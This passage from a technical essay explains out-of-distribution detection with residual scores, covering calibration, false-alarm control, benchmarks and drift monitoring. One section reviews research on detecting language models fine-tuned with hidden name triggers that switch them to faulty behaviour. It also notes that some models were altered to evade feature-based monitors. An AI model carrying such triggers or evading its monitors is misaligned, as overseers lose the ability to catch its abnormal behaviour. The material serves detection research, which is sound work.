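An engineer who needs assurance about one particular calibration set can choose a higher threshold. With 1,000 calibration inputs, setting the threshold at the sixth-largest score keeps the true false-alarm rate below 1% for more than 90% of calibration sets, compared with about half for the tenth-largest. Bates and colleagues also derive a correction that holds for all thresholds at once, so the engineer can choose one after seeing the scores. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025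 to about 0.038.

### When almost all alarms are false

Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day and 0.1% of them are OOD. A test with a 90% detection rate catches 900 of the 1,000 OOD inputs. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 ordinary inputs. Only 900 of the 50,850 flagged inputs, or about 1.8%, are OOD.

If each alarm takes a minute to review, the team needs more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts, and finding each OOD input takes nearly an hour of work. Reviewers may also stop looking carefully when 98 out of 100 alarms are false.

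A detection rate of 90% may be optimistic too. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) cites a standard benchmark in which thresholds that accept 95% of ID inputs also accept 60% to 96% of OOD inputs. At those rates, fewer than 1% of the alarms in the example would be correct.

For half of the alarms to be true at a 90% detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. In the running example, that means raising the threshold from 1.13 to 1.38. The higher threshold has almost no effect on the detection rate for displacements of 2 units, but lowers it from 17% to less than 1% for displacements of 0.3 units. A sensible starting point is the number of alarms that people can review in a day, because a sensitive threshold is less useful than a stricter one if it produces so many alarms that people ignore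 them.

Reviews also provide the OOD examples that were missing at the start. Vishwakarma and colleagues use expert feedback to update the threshold during operation, with a guarantee that the share of OOD inputs accepted stays below a chosen limit. Estimating the detection rate also requires checking a random sample of unflagged inputs, because reviewing only the alarms would not reveal any misses.

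### Controlling the share of false alarms

The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits it to a chosen level q for a batch of m inputs. It sorts their p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position i at which the p-value is at most iq/m, and flags the first i inputs. The procedure has to wait for the whole batch, so it works for a daily review queue but not for a car that must react at once.

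Conformal p-values from the same calibration set depend on one another, since an unusually low set of calibration scores makes them all smaller. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate, on average over calibration sets. Other methods can fail, such as Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of a batch to test whether all its inputs are ordinary. When the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, Fisher's method raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of 5%.

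Bates and colleagues also tested the procedure on credit card transactions, with a refinement that estimates how many inputs are ordinary. At a target FDR of 20%, on average 19.1% of the alarms were false and the test found 68% of the frauds. But a tenth of the transactions in the test batches were fraudulent, compared with less than 0.2% in the full dataset.

Rarity makes the task much harder because a conformal p-value can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration inputs. With the million daily inputs, a target FDR of 10% and 1,000 calibration inputs, the procedure can flag inputs with the smallest possible p-value only if at least 9,990 inputs have it. Even if all 1,000 OOD inputs do, only about 1,000 ordinary inputs will too, so the procedure will typically raise no alarm. Flagging 900 OOD inputs would take about 10,000 calibration inputs, and all 900 would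 have to score higher than every calibration input.

A team may prefer to inspect the ranked list before choosing a cutoff. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) provides upper bounds on the share of false alarms that hold for every cutoff simultaneously, so they remain valid for a cutoff chosen this way.

### Thresholds for groups and for several tests

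A single threshold can give very different false alarm rates for different classes. Suppose half of the ordinary inputs are cats, with the residuals of the running example, and half are dogs, whose variance in each narrow direction is 20% higher. A threshold of about 1.3 flags 5% of all ordinary inputs, but 0.4% of the cats and 9.6% of the dogs. If the share of dogs rises to 90%, the overall rate rises to 8.7%, even though the residuals within each class are distributed as before. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this problem and sets a separate threshold for each class. In the example, thresholds of 1.13 for cats and 1.36 for dogs would flag 5% of each.

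The true class is unknown at test time, so the test has to use the predicted class, and the engineer should group the calibration inputs by predicted class as well. Each group then needs enough calibration inputs, which would total ten million for 1,000 classes and a stable 1% threshold. Merging classes with similar residuals requires fewer inputs, as does dividing each score by the average for its class and using a common threshold. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) instead weights the p-values by side information about each input.

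Running several tests together can also change the false alarm rate. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) accepts an input only if three detectors all accept it, each with a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, and notes that the combination has no joint guarantee. The combined rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the detectors all flag the same ordinary inputs, to 15%, if no two ever flag the same one. When the residual is paired with Hotelling's T², setting each threshold for a 2.5% false alarm rate keeps the total at or below 5%.

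### A reference that did not match

A calibration set helps only if the engineer computes the same statistic on it as the running test does. *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) documents four calibration mistakes made while developing a system that forecasts the load on cloud servers. The system updates its model when its average recent forecast error exceeds a multiple of a reference error. Calibration works the same way for feature residuals as for these forecast errors.

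The first reference came from training data and was too high because records with zero load inflated the error. It also used squared errors, while the running system used absolute ones. Next, the developers averaged the reference errors differently from the live errors. Their third mistake was to require the recent average to exceed the reference mean by one standard deviation, about 0.03, when drift typically raised it by only 0.005. Finally, they required a 30% increase over the reference, which the error rarely reached even during drift.

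The third mistake is confusing the spread of single errors with the spread of their average. Single errors have a standard deviation of 0.03, but the average of 20 independent errors has a standard deviation of only 0.03/√20 ≈ 0.007. A limit based on the smaller figure would have been more sensitive while still allowing for chance. Miao and colleagues instead set the threshold at the reference mean, with no allowance for chance. If the reference matched the live data, the recent average would exceed that threshold about half the time even without drift.

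On one set of server records with no artificial drift, however, the final version raised no alarm in 301 steps. With the threshold at the mean, the reference was probably still too high for the live data, though Miao and colleagues interpret the result as appropriate caution in a stable period. The lack of alarms also hurt accuracy, since updating the model at every step would have reduced its average error from 0.0312 to 0.0139.

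## What residual tests catch and what they miss

Calibration controls how often a residual test flags ordinary inputs. Whether the test catches unfamiliar ones depends on where the network places them in feature space, and a calibration set contains no information about that.

A displacement inside the background adds nothing to the residual, and one that lies mostly inside it adds very little. In the running example, suppose an input moves by 2 units, with only 2% of the squared distance outside the background. Its score rises by 0.08, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate flags it about 15% of the time.

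A displacement in a random direction would be easy to catch, because on average 90% of its squared length would fall in the ninety narrow directions. But training makes a network's features vary along directions that matter for the task, and a residual test may miss an unfamiliar object that combines those directions in a new way.

*Feature collapse* is worse. The network gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a familiar one because training didn't require it to tell them apart. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then tested it on dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. A different background wouldn't help much, since two inputs with the same feature vector get the same score from any function of that vector, so the engineer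 would need another layer or another model.

Near OOD inputs share most of their features with ordinary ones, so they tend to leave small residuals, as the unfamiliar species in iNaturalist did with ViM's network. Small differences in displacement can then change the detection rate considerably. In the running example, with a 5% false alarm rate, the test detects 17% of inputs displaced by 0.3 units, about half of those displaced by 0.5 units and about 90% of those displaced by 0.7 units.

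Attackers can also craft inputs that produce normal-looking activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) attributes this weakness to all tests based on internal features.

### Which scores work on which networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores in their benchmark (2025, revised 2026). They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. The ID data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. For OOD data, they used six other image collections, which they grouped into near, mid and far using CLIP. They used several training methods, with five random seeds for each combination of network and method.

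Their error measure counts how often the model is wrong on the inputs that a score accepts, over all thresholds. Its scale differs from one dataset to the next, so they compared ranks instead of averages. A Friedman test checks whether the scores' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, and Conover's test then compares the scores in pairs. The outcome is a "top clique", a group that contains the winner and whose members the tests cannot tell apart. These scores appeared most often in the top cliques:

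| OOD group | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | No clear leader; PCA residual and ViM among the winners |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA residual |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual with ViM's origin, ViM, pNML |

Energy and maximum logit are margin-based scores, which measure how strongly the classifier responds. CTM compares a feature vector with a typical vector for each class, fDBD measures the vector's distance from the decision boundaries, and NNGuide uses the nearest training features. pNML uses the classifier's output.

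A residual test is thus a natural first choice for a fine-tuned vision transformer and a weaker one for a small convolutional network trained from scratch. But the two networks differ in both pretraining and architecture, so the benchmark can't separate their effects. The training loss matters too. When VGG-13 was trained with a loss that let it abstain for a penalty, the residual was among the best scores for detecting far-OOD inputs.

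### The explanation from neural collapse

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these results to *neural collapse*. Unlike feature collapse, neural collapse concerns the training inputs. Late in training, the feature vectors of each class contract towards their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and the classifier's weights line up with the means. A fully collapsed network with ten classes maps all its training inputs to ten points, which span only nine dimensions around their common mean.

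Eight numbers, all computed from the training features and the weights, measured the degree of collapse. One is the mismatch between weights and class means, which is zero when they line up perfectly. Its average was between 0.03 and 0.13 for VGG-13, depending on the dataset, and between 0.85 and 1.27 for the vision transformer. Scores based on class means and decision boundaries did better on more collapsed networks, and residual scores did better on less collapsed ones.

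A plausible reason is that a collapsed network has discarded most of the variation that doesn't help to separate its classes, which leaves little for a residual to measure. A fine-tuned transformer still has features from pretraining that the new task doesn't use, and an unfamiliar input can change those. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier present their account of the mechanism as exploratory, but they did establish that pairs of networks that differed more in collapse also differed more in their rankings of the scores, with correlation coefficients from 0.37 to 0.70 across training methods. The correlation was weaker but still significant after they controlled for accuracy on ID data.

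If collapse predicts the ranking, an engineer could choose a detector without any OOD data. To test this, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted one logistic model per score, which predicts from the eight numbers whether that score belongs to the top clique. They fitted the models on VGG-13 networks and applied them to ResNet-18 networks, where they recommended about eight of the 22 scores per network. The table shows how far the best recommended score fell short of the best of all 22 on their error measure, where lower is better:

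| Choice | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always CTM, the best fixed choice | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Shortlist predicted from collapse | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist reduces the shortfall by 55% to 80% compared with CTM, but the comparison favors the shortlist because it counts only the best score on each one, which an engineer without OOD data couldn't identify. The random shortlist has the same advantage and achieves much of the reduction. The measurements of collapse still help, since the predicted shortlist beats the random one by 36% for near and mid OOD and by 65% for far OOD.

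However, the predicted shortlist did no better than a random one on fine-tuned vision transformers and on 47 ImageNet models, so the method gives little help on the networks where residual scores are strongest.

### Do anomalies show in low-variance or high-variance directions?

A residual test assumes that anomalies appear in directions along which ordinary inputs vary little. In *Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite for vision-language models. They argue that a feature with almost no variance on ordinary images usually represents a dormant concept or irrelevant noise. The features that vary a lot describe the structure of ordinary objects, so they should change most when a defect disrupts that structure.

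LAKE takes patch features from CLIP for 64 normal images and keeps the 100 features with the highest variance. It compares each patch of a new image, by angle, with the most similar normal patch. The image's score is the largest of these differences plus a smaller contribution from how well the image matches the words "normal" and "anomalous". On MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of industrial products with and without defects, LAKE reached an AUROC of 94.7%, compared with 81.6% when the 100 features were chosen at random. Keeping 50 features, or 150 or more, also gave worse results than keeping 100.

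No experiment tests the 100 features of lowest variance on their own. A random selection mixes high- and low-variance features, so the comparison shows that high-variance features are better than average ones, but it doesn't show that low-variance features are useless.

Single features also differ from the directions that PCA finds. Suppose two features each have a variance of 4 and are almost equal on ordinary inputs. LAKE would keep both, but PCA would leave the difference between them out of the background because it hardly varies. A defect that raises only one of the features changes LAKE's score and also leaves a large residual. LAKE's success may therefore come partly from the low-variance directions that LAKE dismisses.

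The best evidence that low-variance directions help detection is the residual score itself, which ignores high-variance directions and still had an AUROC of 97.7% on close-up textures with ViM's BiT network. The research group EleutherAI made a more direct comparison when it tried to detect unusual behaviour in the language model Mistral 7B. Mahalanobis distance averaged 79.6% when it used only the top principal components and 87.1% when it used all directions.

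Other evidence suggests that high-variance directions are more useful for detection. Li and colleagues applied PCA to ID and OOD features together and kept the top 32 to 256 components, choosing the number that worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average over four ImageNet models. But the selection relied on OOD images, and components chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others. In a separate test on a ResNet-50, they gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity, which reduces the weight of low-variance directions, and detection improved at every step.

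How easily a displacement is detected depends on its size relative to the ordinary spread in that direction. In the running example, the standard deviation is 2 in a wide direction and 0.1 in a narrow one, so an anomaly has to move twenty times as far along a wide direction to stand out equally. Some anomalies may move that far, but we can't tell which from ordinary inputs. This is another reason to record Hotelling's T² alongside the residual.

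### Unusual behaviour in language models

A model may also respond strangely to an input that looks normal. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the search for cases where a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process, without assuming what triggers that process. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) created such cases by fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

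The reference set consisted of *trusted* prompts, which were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test prompts were hard questions with twelve new names from each group. The detector had to flag the Bob-like prompts with no examples of them in the reference set, and without flagging Alice-like prompts just because the questions were harder and the names were new.

Johnston and colleagues mainly used activations from the "residual stream" as features. This is the running sum that a transformer's layers add to, and it is unrelated to the residual of a background. Their scores included Mahalanobis distance from the trusted prompts and the *local outlier factor*, which is high when a point is farther from its neighbours than those neighbours are from their own. These are not residual scores, but they share the assumption that unusual processing should move the features away from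 a fitted description of normal ones.

Averaged over question types, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 84.6% on Mistral and 76.2% on Llama, while Mahalanobis distance had 81.6% and 74.1%. The 81.6% is lower than the 87.1% for Mahalanobis distance in EleutherAI's earlier report, so the advantage of using all directions may be smaller than it appeared there.

The averages hide large differences between question types. The next table covers four types on which both models had learned the faulty rule. It gives the mean AUROC over all the detectors in the study and, in brackets, the AUROC of the best one, chosen with hindsight:

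| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4 (100) | 93.2 (100) |
| Multiplication | 88.6 (100) | 92.1 (100) |
| City populations | 90.9 (98.7) | 49.4 (58.1) |
| Sentiment | 48.8 (76.0) | 52.8 (74.1) |

Some detectors were perfect on arithmetic, but on city populations the same methods worked well for one model and failed for the other. More elaborate scores rarely changed the results much. On Llama, a score that counts the sparse-autoencoder entries active on a test prompt but never on a trusted one averaged 73.7%, almost the same as Mahalanobis distance.

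In its report on the Llama experiments, EleutherAI calls the results discouraging. Llama followed the faulty rules less strongly than Mistral on the non-arithmetic questions, which may explain some of the failures. But it still clearly followed them on some question types where detection failed, so these methods can miss abnormal behaviour that matters. The squared distance between the average Alice-like and Bob-like features, divided by the total variance, predicted whether detection would succeed. This ratio was lower for Llama than for Mistral. An engineer can't calculate it in advance, because that requires examples of the anomalous behaviour. EleutherAI then gave the work lower priority.

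Even a successful detector of this kind does not detect errors. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer (82.8%) than on questions where it gives the wrong one (79.0%). Ordinary differences between the trusted and test questions can also interfere with detection. In one set of science questions, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions. Detectors averaged only 52.4% on this set with Mistral, perhaps because the change in answers masked the change in behaviour.

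Keenan and colleagues make small random changes to the model's parameters and check whether the loss on a new input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted inputs, instead of measuring distances in feature space. If it does not, the model probably processes the new input differently. They report AUROCs above 98% for several kinds of hidden trigger in language models, including models altered to evade feature-based tests. The method runs many versions of the model, so it takes much more compute than calculating a residual.

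### Test sets with the wrong images

Published detection rates are only as reliable as the OOD images behind them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background:

| OOD test set | Images with an ImageNet object |
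|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlaps with an ImageNet class. Places, for example, contains hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases, an object from an ImageNet class is in the image by chance, such as a plate next to a table knife.

These images limit measured performance. A perfect detector would give all true OOD images high scores and treat the others as ordinary. On Species, it would still accept 95% of the 57% of images that show ImageNet objects, so its FPR95 would be 54% and its AUROC about 72%. A better model can also score worse. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer was confident because it correctly recognised oranges in the background, and this counted as a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the picture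 for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so it was credited with detecting the image.

Wang and colleagues removed four overlapping categories from Textures for their ViM tests, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that about 20% of the remaining images still showed ImageNet objects. A detector that treated those images as ordinary could reach an AUROC of about 90% at most. The plain residual reached 97.7%, so it must have given most of them high scores too. It was apparently responding to unusual appearance as well as unusual content, which helps in detecting camera faults but causes false alarms if only new classes matter.

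Bitterwolf and colleagues compiled a cleaner test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They added synthetic "unit tests", such as noise images, that look nothing like real photographs and should be easy to reject. Many detectors that did well on photographs failed these unit tests.

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, tested 296 vision transformers on both parts. Mahalanobis distance on models pretrained on ImageNet-21K gave the best results on NINCO, with an FPR95 below 30%, but some of these models still accepted between 20% and 80% of the synthetic images. The fine-tuning learning rate explained much of the difference. For most pretrained models, a rate of 0.01 brought the FPR95 on the synthetic images close to zero, while a rate of 0.03 never brought it below 30%. Some of the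 failing models were among the most accurate on ordinary images.

In models pretrained with CLIP, feature-based scores such as Mahalanobis distance and ViM often had an FPR95 above 90%, so the good results for residual scores on fine-tuned vision transformers do not extend to all such transformers. LAKE also uses CLIP, so differences in pretraining may partly explain the disagreement about high and low variance.

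### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even with better test sets, OOD detection remains difficult because the detector learns only from ID data. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues (not the group behind the kernel test) studied when OOD detection is *learnable*, which roughly means that with enough ID samples, the detector's error gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. They proved that OOD detection can be unlearnable even if no input can be both ID and OOD. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* strengthens the result by showing that learning can still fail when the detector's complexity is unlimited and the number of samples can depend on the distributions.

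A finite sample is consistent with infinitely many in-distribution (ID) distributions. A new input that falls between two reference inputs may belong to the same distribution or to an OOD distribution that fills the gap, and the sample alone isn't enough to tell which. Knowing the OOD distribution's general form doesn't always help. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that even when only one pair of distributions is possible, detection can be unlearnable unless a certain condition holds. It also gives a separate necessary condition for success measured by AUROC.

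The theorems rule out a detector guaranteed to work on every kind of anomaly, but not a detector for a particular kind. For example, *A Closer Look* proves that detection is learnable if every ID input is more than some known distance τ from every OOD input. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a reference input, because no OOD input can be that close.

Even a learnable detection problem can require too many reference inputs to be practical. Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly through a ball of radius 2τ in 100 dimensions. Each reference input covers at most 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the volume, so covering most of the ball would take around 10³⁰ of them. In ten dimensions, the corresponding minimum is about 1,000. Assuming that the background is low-dimensional makes the problem manageable, but this assumption cannot be proved from the reference set alone. If anomalies do leave the background,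 the residual test works, and the theorems do not contradict this.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach because having unusual features is not the same as coming from a different distribution. They argue that a better score cannot fix this, since a classifier trained only on in-distribution classes need not learn what distinguishes them from other inputs.

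Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features and tested it on new images. Real detectors are never given labeled OOD features, so they call the classifier's remaining errors irreducible. These errors were substantial on difficult OOD sets for all four ImageNet models they tried. Even a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data had more than 5% irreducible error, measured as 100% minus the AUROC.

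The usual remedies also had problems. Training a network to be uncertain on a set of outliers improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on ordinary classes with changed appearance by more than 10%. Adding an extra class for "anything else" worked only when the training examples for that class resembled the later anomalies. In one experiment, a classifier trained to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

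A perfect description of the ID data wouldn't be enough either. In their simplest example, ID values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD values follow a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring values by how improbable they are under the true ID distribution gives an AUROC of about 86%. Treating larger values as more suspicious gives 92%, but choosing that rule requires knowing which side the anomalies are on.

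Some of these claims are too strong. The "irreducible" error is not a true lower bound, because a linear classifier can't separate OOD inputs that lie on both sides of the ordinary ones. If half of the anomalies in the running example moved by +2 units along a narrow direction and half by −2, the linear classifier would do no better than chance, while the residual test would catch nearly all of them. For the largest model, an error of slightly over 5% would still allow an AUROC of nearly 95%. Li and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to irrelevant features in the score, so the information is often present in the features even if we can't tell where from ID data.

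The best reply is to claim only that an alarm means the background does not cover the input. That is useful to know wherever the input came from, and it is a good reason to pass the case to a person. But this only supports acting on alarms. The absence of an alarm is not evidence that the answer is right, because the network that had never seen a dog would have labelled every dog as something else, and most of those errors would have raised no alarm.

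### An acceptance test for a new detector

These failures suggest a short series of checks before a residual test goes into use:

1. Fix the layer, the normalisation, the background and the threshold. Then measure the false alarm rate on fresh ordinary inputs, both overall and for each predicted class.
2. Try obvious faults, such as black frames, pure noise and heavy blur. Good results on near OOD do not guarantee that the test will catch these.
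3. Collect a few hundred unfamiliar inputs of each kind that the system is likely to meet, and remove by hand any that contain a known class. With only 100 inputs and 90 detections, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.
4. Report the detection rate for each kind separately at the chosen threshold, since an average can hide a kind that the test misses entirely.
5. For each kind that the test misses, train a nonlinear classifier to separate its features from ordinary ones, and check it on new inputs. If the classifier fails too, the features have probably collapsed, and another layer or model is needed. If it succeeds, try Hotelling's T² or normalised Mahalanobis distance.
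6. Count how many of the model's errors the test stops, and compare this with the maximum logit at the same false alarm rate. The maximum logit needs no background, so a residual test is worth maintaining only if it stops errors that the maximum logit lets through.

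## When the inputs drift away from the background

An acceptance test measures how well a detector works on the day it goes into use. After that, the ordinary inputs can change even if the model doesn't, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner, customers switch to a new phone, or winter arrives. The feature vectors of ordinary inputs then have a new mean μ′ and a new covariance matrix Σ′, but the detector still subtracts the old mean μ and measures the residual along the old directions, the columns of R.

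The coordinates Rᵀ(z − μ) now have mean Rᵀ(μ′ − μ) and covariance RᵀΣ′R. The expected squared length of a random vector is the sum of its variances plus the squared length of its mean, so the average score of ordinary inputs becomes

E[s] = tr(RᵀΣ′R) + ‖Rᵀ(μ′ − μ)‖².

The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix, which here gives the total variance outside the background. The formula holds for any distribution with a finite variance. In the running example, the first term is 0.90 before the drift and the second is zero. Several kinds of drift follow from it:

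- **The mean moves inside the background.** Neither term changes. Every ordinary input could move 20 units along a wide direction, into a region where the model has seen almost no data, and the alarm rate would stay at 5%. Hotelling's T² would show this drift.
- **The mean moves outside the background.** The average score rises by the square of the distance. With the 5% threshold of 1.13, a move of 0.3 units raises the false alarm rate to 17%, and a move of 0.7 units raises it to about 90%. These equal the detection rates for single anomalies of the same size, since the score can't distinguish an anomaly from an ordinary input that has drifted equally far.
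- **A background direction tilts.** If one of the ten wide directions turns by 10 degrees towards a narrow one, it adds a variance of 4 × sin²(10°) ≈ 0.12 to the residual. The average score rises only from 0.90 to 1.02, but the false alarm rate rises to about 24%.
- **Two changes cancel.** If the residual variance falls by 20% while the mean moves 0.42 units outside the background, the average score stays at 0.90 and the false alarm rate stays close to 5%. A drift test on the residual scores would miss this change, but one that compares the feature vectors themselves could detect it.

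### More alarms or fewer

If the variance in all ninety narrow directions rises by 20%, the average score rises from 0.90 to 1.08. The threshold of 1.13 was 1.7 standard deviations above the average and is now only about 0.3 standard deviations above it. The false alarm rate therefore jumps from 5% to about 36%, which the people who review the alarms will notice.

A fall of 20% is easier to overlook because it lowers the average score to 0.72 and the false alarm rate to less than 0.1%. But the test also misses more weak anomalies. Its detection rate falls from 17% to less than 1% for displacements of 0.3 units, and from about half to 13% for displacements of 0.5 units. Lowering the threshold to about 0.9 would bring the false alarm rate back to 5% and catch 21% of the 0.3-unit displacements.

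Some faults shrink the residual. A lens that slips out of focus can lower the score, as blur did for the variational autoencoder of Yamaç and colleagues. A low alarm count therefore doesn't prove that the system is working properly, and the alarm rate needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. With 10,000 ordinary inputs a day and a threshold that flags 5% of them, the team should expect about 500 alarms, with a standard deviation of 22. A day with five alarms needs investigating as much as a day with 3,600.

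### Drift or overfitting?

In a single-author preprint, Balachandran reports that thresholds based on training inputs gave a false alarm rate of 19.4% instead of the intended 10%, and attributes the excess to drift. The rate ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 times the intended one, depending on the type of model. The models included image classifiers, general-purpose image encoders such as CLIP, and models for text and scanned documents.

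Balachandran also tried to fix the thresholds by adjusting the stored reference. Moving its mean to match the test inputs recovered none of the gap. Matching both mean and variance recovered about 75% of it, which would lower the false alarm rate to roughly 12%. That correction used the true mean and variance of the ordinary test inputs, which a deployed system doesn't know. Estimating them from the incoming stream recovered only about 38% of it.

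The variance in the formula had grown, while the mean had hardly changed. Overfitting produces the same pattern because it enlarges the residuals of new inputs without shifting them in any particular direction. A new camera or a new group of users would normally shift the mean too.

The size of the gap is also consistent with overfitting. In the running example, a 6% increase in residual variance is enough to raise the false alarm rate from 10% to 19%, and fitting PCA to about 370 reference inputs would cause that increase without any drift. Balachandran's reference sets are mostly much larger, but many of the networks had been trained on those same inputs, and the preprint also estimates the rescaling of the features from training inputs alone. Overfitting is a less certain explanation for the general-purpose encoders, which had not been trained on these tasks. Their gap could still come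 from the rescaling, or from a real difference between the training and test data.

An engineer can separate overfitting from drift by comparing scores on the reference set, held-out inputs from the same period, and recent inputs. The difference between the first two measures overfitting, and the difference between the last two measures drift. Balachandran's experiment measures only overfitting, so it provides little evidence of how quickly a threshold becomes outdated.

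### Alarms that are correct relative to an old reference

When ordinary inputs have drifted, it is unclear what counts as a false alarm, because the inputs are normal for today's system but out-of-distribution relative to the old reference set. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, show how this can confuse an evaluation. They simulated a system whose decisions influence which situations it encounters, at demand levels 5, 7 and 9. A drift detector compared batches of records with a reference collected at level 7. None of the 45 batches contained a fault, yet the detector raised 29 alarms, an apparent false alarm rate of 64%.

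| Demand level | Batches with an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15 of 15 |
| 7 (matches the reference) | 0 of 15 |
| 9 | 14 of 15 |

All the alarms came from the two levels at which demand had changed. Zhu and Chang therefore treat an alarm as a sign that the reference needs renewing, not as evidence of a fault. They call the pattern descriptive because they set no sensitivity target for the detector in advance. Fifteen batches without an alarm are also compatible with an underlying false alarm rate of up to 18%. Still, the breakdown shows that a false alarm rate means little without the reference used to measure it. A team that reports "36% false alarms on clean data" should say whether the clean data came from the same period as the calibration set.

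### When most inputs raise an alarm

Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, tested what happens when recordings drift from a real model's training data. Their monitor takes the 1,024 features that a fixed detector computes just before its final layer and measures their Mahalanobis distance to two reference sets, one of genuine speech and one of known fakes. If a recording is close to exactly one set, the system accepts the detector's answer. If it is close to both or neither, the monitor sends it for review.

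They tested four detectors, using two designs (AASIST and MHFA), each trained separately on the ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5 benchmarks. The test recordings came from both benchmarks and from In-the-Wild, a more realistic collection. Each cell below gives the detector's equal error rate, followed by the share of recordings the monitor flagged, both in per cent. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech.

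| Detector and training set | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, 2019 | 0.1 / 17.9 | 10.9 / 23.2 | 7.0 / 75.5 |
| MHFA, 2019 | 1.4 / 21.0 | 17.5 / 20.3 | 7.3 / 58.3 |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 7.8 / 99.7 | 3.6 / 78.0 | 8.6 / 90.7 |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | 18.2 / 95.1 | 4.4 / 81.1 | 18.2 / 79.5 |

The monitor flagged many recordings even when they came from the benchmark a detector was trained on, up to 81% for ASVspoof 5. One reason is that the test recordings have different speakers and speech synthesisers from the training recordings. Genuine speech had shifted as well as fake speech, which Prokeš and colleagues attribute to the variety of audio compression and recording conditions in ASVspoof 5. They also set the distance limits at the 95th percentile of the training recordings' distances, so overfitting probably accounts for some of the alarms.

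The monitor's main purpose was to stop fakes from passing as genuine. The AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 59.4% of the fakes in the 2019 benchmark, and with the monitor only 0.15% were accepted and unflagged. But the monitor flagged 99.7% of all the recordings in that benchmark, and flagging the same share at random would have left about 0.18%. The result on ASVspoof 5 itself is better evidence that the monitor helps. It reduced the share of fakes that got through from 32.3% to 0.02% while flagging 78% of the recordings, whereas flagging that many at random would have left about 7%.

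These results may not carry over to a residual test. To stabilise the distance, Prokeš and colleagues replace each covariance matrix with a weighted average of 10% the original matrix and 90% a multiple of the identity matrix. In the running example, this would shrink the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest from 400 to about 2. Their monitor therefore works almost like a plain distance from the centre and gives little extra weight to the narrow directions that a residual test depends on.

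### Single inputs and windows

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried both single-input scores and drift tests on batches, or windows, of images. They trained three networks to classify aerial photographs from one collection, then tested them on two others, keeping only the classes that the collections share. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on UCMerced, a collection of land-use images, and a vision transformer's fell from 98.8% to 91.5%.

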